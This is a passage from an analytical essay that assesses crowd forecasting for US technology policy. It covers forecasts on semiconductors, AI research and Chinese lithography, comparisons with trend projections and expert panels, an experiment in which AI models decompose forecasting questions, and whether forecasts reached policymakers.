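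INFER meant the second list to add to the first, but the two reflect different ideas of the competition. The Commission was advising one government on how to stay ahead of its rivals, so its list includes things a government can protect or deny to others, such as trade secrets and chips. The OECD's statistics are suited to a ranking. INFER planned to compare the United States with China, the European Union, India and the United Kingdom, and the OECD factors cover what statisticians can count in all of them. Both lists include talent and research, but the OECD list has no separate factor for chips, national strategy or the protection of technology.

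### From microelectronics to a product page

The microelectronics factor concerned how far the United States could "regain and retain a two-generation lead" in chip technology. (A generation is roughly one step to smaller, denser circuits.) INFER did not specify whom the lead would be over, and the answer depends on which rival is meant.

Several questions were about American subsidies. One, on a tax credit for chipmakers, cites the chapter of the Commission's report it came from. The crowd gave a 56 percent chance to a credit for manufacturing but not design, which Congress passed in July 2022. It also gave an 84 percent chance to at least $2.5 billion for advanced packaging (techniques for joining several chips into one component), and the CHIPS and Science Act provided $2.5 billion. Both chambers' bills already contained that sum, so forecasters mainly had to judge whether Congress would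 pass a bill in time.

Other questions were about chip production. Samsung and TSMC, the leading Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers, started volume production of 3-nanometer chips before the deadline of September 17, 2023. The American company Intel did not, and the crowd's final forecast gave it a 5 percent chance of doing so. The crowd gave an 83 percent chance to the correct range, 5 to 10 percent, for the US share of ASML's lithography sales in 2022. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, so this share gives some idea of how much new manufacturing capacity was going to the United States. The crowd put the chance that TSMC would announce a European plant by the end of 2022 at 0 percent after rounding, and TSMC did not announce one in that time.

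The crowd gave a 91 percent chance that China would produce 300 to 400 billion chips in 2022, which it did. China had made 359.4 billion the year before, so the range covered anything from a moderate fall to a moderate rise. The crowd gave a 3 percent chance that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading maker of lithography machines, would list a new machine on its website in 2022, and the company listed none.

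The crowd was right about nearly all of these, though several questions, like the 2022 trade questions, stayed open until the end of the year. It is less clear what the answers show about a two-generation lead. The answer to the 3-nanometer question is the most direct evidence, and it suggests that Intel was behind TSMC and Samsung. China appeared to be behind, though, since the Shanghai company's machines supported only 90-nanometer chips. China's total output says little about the lead because it counts a simple chip in a washing machine the same as an advanced processor.

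The question about the website is even weaker. According to the background text for forecasters, the company had announced delivery of a new chip-packaging machine that was not on its site. It could therefore make a breakthrough without listing the machine, and the answer would stay "no." The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* similarly describes forecasts of Chinese lithography from the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Metaculus as useful but sensitive to wording.

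The race looks very different in the questions based on OECD data, where the European Union is a leading competitor. Forecasters estimated which country or union would come second in high-impact AI articles in 2022 and which would come second in citations. The European Union came second on both, ahead of at least one of the United States and China. Forecasters had given it a 76 percent chance for articles and 59 percent for citations. Other questions covered AI patents and China's share of contributions to widely copied AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the microelectronics questions, Europe matters mainly as the home of ASML, while Taiwan and South Korea are at the front. The October 2022 controls changed the position in microelectronics at once, but would barely show in a count of that year's articles.

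A single statistic can mislead an official about China's position, even within one topic. INFER's May post called China a world leader in AI patents. A few months later, the crowd gave a 73 percent chance that China's share of the world's granted AI patents in 2022 would be between 5 and 7 percent, as measured by Stanford University's AI Index. Both can be true if China publishes far more patent applications than are granted.

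### Drivers and signals without forecasts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, published its own method for judging the AI race in May 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups the relevant factors into four pillars: science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. Like INFER, GAO uses the terms "drivers" and "signals," but with slightly different meanings. A signal at INFER measures how a driver is moving, while GAO's drivers and signals are both indicators that analysts measure. In GAO's framework, a driver is an action or condition that helps cause an outcome, and a signal shows progress toward it. For example, if the outcome were influence over global technical standards, a driver could be funding for engineers to attend standards meetings, and a signal could be the number of a country's proposals that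 become standards.

GAO attributes its framework to published literature, a survey, interviews and meetings with experts, and review by its own specialists. The shared vocabulary is not evidence that GAO borrowed from INFER.

GAO's method has four steps, none of which is a forecast: choose the outcomes that policymakers care about, identify drivers and signals, analyze the data, and develop policy options. Starting with the outcome addresses the problem in INFER's two lists, because analysts have to state what the competition is for before they pick statistics. An official worried about military computing and one worried about exports of AI software would then deliberately measure different things. But GAO observes that competitiveness depends on whether a country can sustain and improve its abilities over time, and data on the present can't settle that. An analyst could add forecasts to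 the framework by asking a crowd to predict where each signal will be in a year.

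## Tests of accuracy and of usefulness to policymakers

Adding a crowd's forecasts to a framework like GAO's is worthwhile only if they are better than those one analyst could make by extending each trend on a spreadsheet. In March 2021, CSET compared the two for the 16 Foretell metrics that had resolved by then.

### Sixteen metrics against their past trends

CSET divided each error by the width of the historical projection's 95 percent interval, the same scale it used for trend departure. For US–China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd forecast was $510 billion, and the actual total was $560 billion. The interval was $151 billion wide, so the projection's error was 0.5 (75 ÷ 151) and the crowd's was 0.3 (50 ÷ 151). Forecasters correctly expected trade to fall below its trend but overestimated the shortfall.

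Across all 16 metrics, the crowd's mean error was 0.34 and the projection's was 0.56 (CSET gives 0.55 elsewhere in the same post). The crowd was more accurate on eight metrics and the projection on three. CSET counted the other five as ties because the two errors differed by less than 0.1.

CSET wrote that the crowd had "significantly" outperformed the projection but reported no statistical test. If the two methods were equally good, the crowd would win at least eight of the 11 decided contests about 11 percent of the time. That figure assumes the metrics were independent, but some weren't, since two covered Defense Department spending on AI and two covered facial recognition.

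CSET urged caution because the sample was small and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions had stayed open during the period they asked about, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer. Where this risk seemed greatest, CSET recalculated the crowd forecast as of an earlier date and found no material difference in any case. It promised to close later questions before the period they asked about began, but the 2022 chip trade questions stayed open all year.

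The comparison also makes the crowd look better than it should, because the projections did unusually badly. If their errors had followed a normal distribution with the stated intervals, their mean error would have been about 0.2, and about four of the 16 metrics would have ended up more than 0.3 away from the projection, instead of the 12 that did. The pandemic of 2020 had broken many of the trends that the formula was extending. Beating the formula in such a year is some evidence for the method, since it is supposed to catch breaks in trends. But the crowd's error of 0.34 would be larger than that of a projection working as designed, and it is hard to tell from this sample whether the crowd would do better in a calm year or just raise false alarms.

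In one important false alarm, forecasters expected the Defense Department's AI contracts and grants to come in well above the projection, but these came in below it. Forecasters also failed to predict sharp falls in funding for facial recognition companies and in media controversy about the technology, both of which they had expected to stay on trend.

The mistake about defense spending affects the scenarios for 2025. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) reported that the two outcomes CSET had called most likely both involved rising Defense Department investment in AI. If an analyst reverses only that driver in the October 2020 example, Tense Economic-Security Balance falls from three of three drivers pointing toward it to two of three. Domestic and Securitized falls from three of five to two of five, and Virtually Integrated, which CSET had thought the world was moving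 away from, rises from two of five to three of five. This isn't a corrected ranking, because the other drivers would need updating too, but it shows how easily one wrong forecast could change the order when a scenario had so few drivers.

CSET found the errors informative because they show where conventional wisdom is wrong. That is a fair reason to keep records of forecasts, but an official who relied on a mistaken forecast would have learned of the error only afterward.

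### The crowd as a referee between experts

An accurate forecast may not help resolve a policy argument if the people arguing already agree about what is being forecast. In *Wisdom of the crowd as arbiter of expert disagreement*, Page (2021) looked for cases where they disagree about it. The paper describes the study of the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley that CSET used to develop its issue campaigns. CSET surveyed 17 stakeholders and divided them into those who expected the relationship to improve over five years and those who expected it to stay the same or get worse. It then compared both groups' forecasts with more than 2,700 forecasts from nearly 400 people on Foretell.

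The two groups' forecasts differed by a statistically significant amount on three metrics. The optimists forecast higher revenue and more valuable defense contracts for the big technology companies, and higher public confidence in the military. The crowd sided with the less optimistic group on all three.

Forecasts could not help resolve the widest disagreement, which was about cause and effect. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger US technology sector would improve the relationship, and nobody in the other group agreed. A strong sector might have more to offer the Pentagon, or it might need the Pentagon's money less, and a revenue figure can't show which effect is larger. If the crowd forecasts lower revenue, therefore, only the optimists who think strong companies make willing partners should become less hopeful. The forecast doesn't support the other group's view, because that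 group never thought strong companies would help.

Seventeen people is a very small sample for comparing two groups. If the groups are about equal in size, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is around one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for survey research. The groups may therefore have really disagreed on some metrics that showed no significant difference. Some of the significant results may also be luck. Suppose, for illustration, that CSET had compared the groups on 20 unrelated metrics where they didn't really differ. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference would have been 64 percent. The chance of finding three or more would have been only about 8 percent, so luck alone is not the most likely explanation for all three.

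Temperament is harder to rule out as an explanation. Optimistic people may expect rising revenue, bigger contracts and better relations without inferring any of these from the others. The groups' forecasts would then differ just as CSET found, but correcting someone's forecast of contract spending would not change their view of relations.

The crowd's record was weaker than CSET suggests when it calls the crowd "akin to a reliable third party" in such disputes. The forecast of contracts for the big technology companies was for 2024, about three years ahead, and forecasters' accuracy starts to decline at that range. Defense spending on AI was also one of the subjects the crowd had just got wrong.

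CSET hoped that stakeholders would adjust their expectations and disagree less, but it reported no such change and called the study a proof of concept. Testing for one would have taken fairly little extra work. CSET already had the stakeholders' forecasts from before they saw the crowd's, so it could have shown the crowd's forecasts to half of the stakeholders and then surveyed all of them again. With 17 people, though, the test could have detected only a very large change.

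### Experts and the crowd on Chinese lithography

In *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, RAND compared the crowd with a panel of experts using the Delphi method. Experts in a Delphi panel typically make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. This is meant to let them learn from each other without the most senior or talkative person taking over. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, call traditional meetings "an inefficient and ineffective method for making forecasts."

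The crowd's two questions came from a small issue decomposition. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that the project began with the effects of US export controls and narrowed to whether China could make its own lithography machines by a certain date. One question was about immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and the other was about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print much finer patterns and are made commercially only by ASML. A Chinese machine had to work at roughly half the speed of ASML's latest model to count, and machines used only for research or demonstration did not qualify.

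Forecasting was open from October 22 to November 30, 2024. The table's early November figures come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and its final figures come from the DUV and EUV question pages.

| Would a Chinese organization produce such a machine? | Crowd's "yes," early November | Crowd's "yes," at closing |
|---|---|---|
| DUV, before 2026 | 25% | 37% |
| EUV, before 2030 | 32% | 45% |

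The answer to the DUV question was almost certainly no. RANE's *China mass production of immersion DUV lithography machines begins* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had begun producing the machines by July 2026 and planned to ship about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027. If the answer was no, the crowd's final forecast of 37% would get a Brier score of 2 × 0.37² = 0.27, better than the 0.5 for a forecast of 50%. Its forecast in early November would have scored 0.13, so the crowd moved away from the right answer in its last few weeks. RAND had announced that it would not score either question because the researchers were interested in a longer time horizon, so forecasters had less reason than usual to be careful.

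The expert panel was slightly more accurate, according to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). Even if that is right, it is very weak evidence about which method is better. The EUV question can't resolve "no" until 2030, so unless China builds an EUV machine sooner, only the DUV question can be used to compare the two groups' accuracy. On a single question that resolves "no", whoever gave the lowest probability scores best, so someone who believed China would never build either machine would have beaten both groups.

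Neither question closely matched what Dang wanted to know, which was how China might end its dependence on foreign equipment. Dang listed several routes, including domestic research, partnerships with foreign companies, hiring foreign engineers, reverse engineering and theft. A government would respond to some of these with visa rules or counterintelligence and to others with export controls, but a yes or no answer about the finished machine doesn't show which route China took. The forecasters' written rationales might help more here than their percentages.

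The choice of milestone also matters. In June 2026, a month before the news that production had begun, the AI Futures Project argued that any forecast of Chinese immersion DUV should start from the mid-2030s, and any forecast of commercial-scale EUV from the late 2030s. Its DUV milestone was a commercially mature machine able to make 7-nanometer chips, which is much more demanding than a first shipment of five machines. An official who asked only when China would be able to make DUV machines could hear "this year" from one source and "in ten years" from another, and both could be right.

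Who is in the crowd also affects its accuracy. RAND selected 50 of the platform's best participants as Pro Forecasters, and they outperformed the whole crowd throughout the 2024 season. If RAND chose them based on results from before that season, their lead suggests that some participants were more skilled than others. But RAND measured them against the crowd, so their lead doesn't show that they would beat subject experts or a trend line.

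### An experiment on decomposition itself

All of these comparisons measure who best answers a given set of signpost questions. A more basic test is whether breaking up the original question improves the answer to it.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition with AI forecasters on a random sample of 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as court rulings, regulations and economic statistics. An AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions for each, meant to be informative about the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question using all of that material. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro forecast the same 500 questions using only GPT-5's research on the main question.

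The smaller questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. (These scores count only the "yes" term and would be about 0.28 and 0.26 on the scale used for Foretell's questions.) To check whether this was luck, Bosse and colleagues resampled the results 10,000 times, and decomposition scored better in 94.4 percent of the resamples. They call the improvement significant, though it falls just short of the conventional 95 percent even on the more lenient one-sided test.

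Their breakdown of the scores makes the result look less encouraging. A Brier score depends partly on calibration, which is good when, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. It also depends on how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't, which Bosse and colleagues call refinement. About 29 percent of the events in their full set of questions happened. A forecaster who answered 29 percent every time would have had perfect calibration but no refinement, and the forecasts would have been useless for telling which events were more likely.

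| | Without smaller questions | With smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Refinement (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The whole improvement came from calibration, and refinement got slightly worse. One possible explanation is that the AI models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes," with average forecasts of 37 to 42 percent across the full set, and the smaller questions corrected some of that. If so, simply lowering every forecast might have produced much of the same improvement. The estimates are rough because they come from sorting 500 forecasts into ten groups, and the drop in refinement could easily be chance. Still, officials usually want to know which of several events is coming, and these results don't show that decomposition helped with that.

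The design also doesn't establish that decomposition caused the improvement. The forecasts with smaller questions drew on extra research, which GPT-5 did two days after the research on the main questions. A fairer comparison would have included the same amount of extra research on the undivided question, done on the same day.

In the AI experiment, a useless smaller question could at worst make a checkable forecast less accurate. Foretell's big questions had no agreed answer to score forecasts against, so forecasts on a useless signpost could have an excellent Brier score and still mislead an official about the scenario. For example, more accurate forecasts on the question about Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment's website would not have made that question more relevant.

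Forecasters could apply the value-of-information test from *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* to a long-range outcome that can eventually be checked, such as whether Chinese companies will make most of the AI chips used in China by 2035. They would estimate its probability twice, once assuming that a signpost resolves "yes" and once assuming "no." The gap between the estimates would show whether the forecasters consider the signpost relevant, though nobody could check the outcome until 2035.

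### What policymakers did with the forecasts

In December 2024 RAND published a review of the platform's impact, which describes five collaborations.

| Subject | What RAND said the forecasts were for |
|---|---|
| Russian disinformation and the 2025 German elections | Giving RAND researchers a one-year outlook on Russian influence in Germany |
| China's lithography machines | Helping to inform proposed policy actions |
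| Security in Africa | Informing future analysis and published commentaries |
| Security hotspots around the world | Making decision-makers more aware of unlikely but very harmful events |
| Pandemics and bioweapons | Studying long-term risks, with questions due to open in 2025 |

Nearly all of these are intentions. In four of the five cases, the immediate users were researchers at RAND, who might later pass something on to officials. Only the project on security hotspots had a US government body as its direct client, which RAND did not name. That shows that someone in government wanted the forecasts, but RAND didn't identify any decision that a forecast changed, in this case or the others. RAND (2025) again described the platform's purpose as informing policy decisions, without giving an example of a decision it had informed.

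The lithography project shows how slowly forecasts can reach policymakers through published research. The crowd finished forecasting in November 2024, but RAND didn't publish its comparison until May 2026, more than four months after the deadline in the DUV question. RAND may have briefed officials privately before then.

The platform's scores give the least assurance about unlikely but very harmful events, which are a natural subject for government. Suppose the true chance of a naval attack is 2 percent and the crowd says 4 percent. The crowd's estimate is double the true risk, yet its expected Brier score is only 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 worse than that of a 2 percent forecast. Detecting the error would take a very large number of such questions, though it would matter to an official deciding how much to spend on preparations.

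Even a clear improvement in accuracy may not affect a decision. Suppose that preparing for a Chinese DUV machine costs $1 billion and would prevent $3 billion of harm if the machine appeared (both figures are invented). Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above one in three. The crowd's move from 25 to 37 percent in November 2024 would have led an official to prepare, which would have turned out worse than not preparing. If preparing would instead prevent $10 billion of harm, it would have been worthwhile at either probability, and the official could have ignored the update. Forecasts are most useful to officials who have worked out roughly what probability would justify acting, and few policy debates establish this.

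Officials may neglect crowd forecasts for reasons other than narrow questions and missing context, the problems CSET meant issue decomposition to fix. An official may understand which driver a forecast belongs to and still prefer an analyst who can answer follow-up questions, or may have already committed to a policy. Better decomposition would not help much in either case.

Supporters of forecasting can reasonably reply to the lack of documented effects that national security decisions are often secret and have many causes, so an outsider could rarely trace one to a forecast even if forecasts mattered a good deal. CSET also hoped for a benefit that doesn't depend on changing any particular decision. A record of what officials and the crowd expected makes it harder to overlook a later surprise, such as the Defense Department's lower-than-expected AI spending.

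Stebbins and colleagues make the more modest claim that forecasting can help intelligence analysts express uncertainty and write sharper questions. This would be easier for busy officials, who would keep reading the kind of assessment they already read. It would also make the forecasts' influence even harder to measure, because a crowd's forecast of 37 percent would reach the official as one part of an analyst's judgment.
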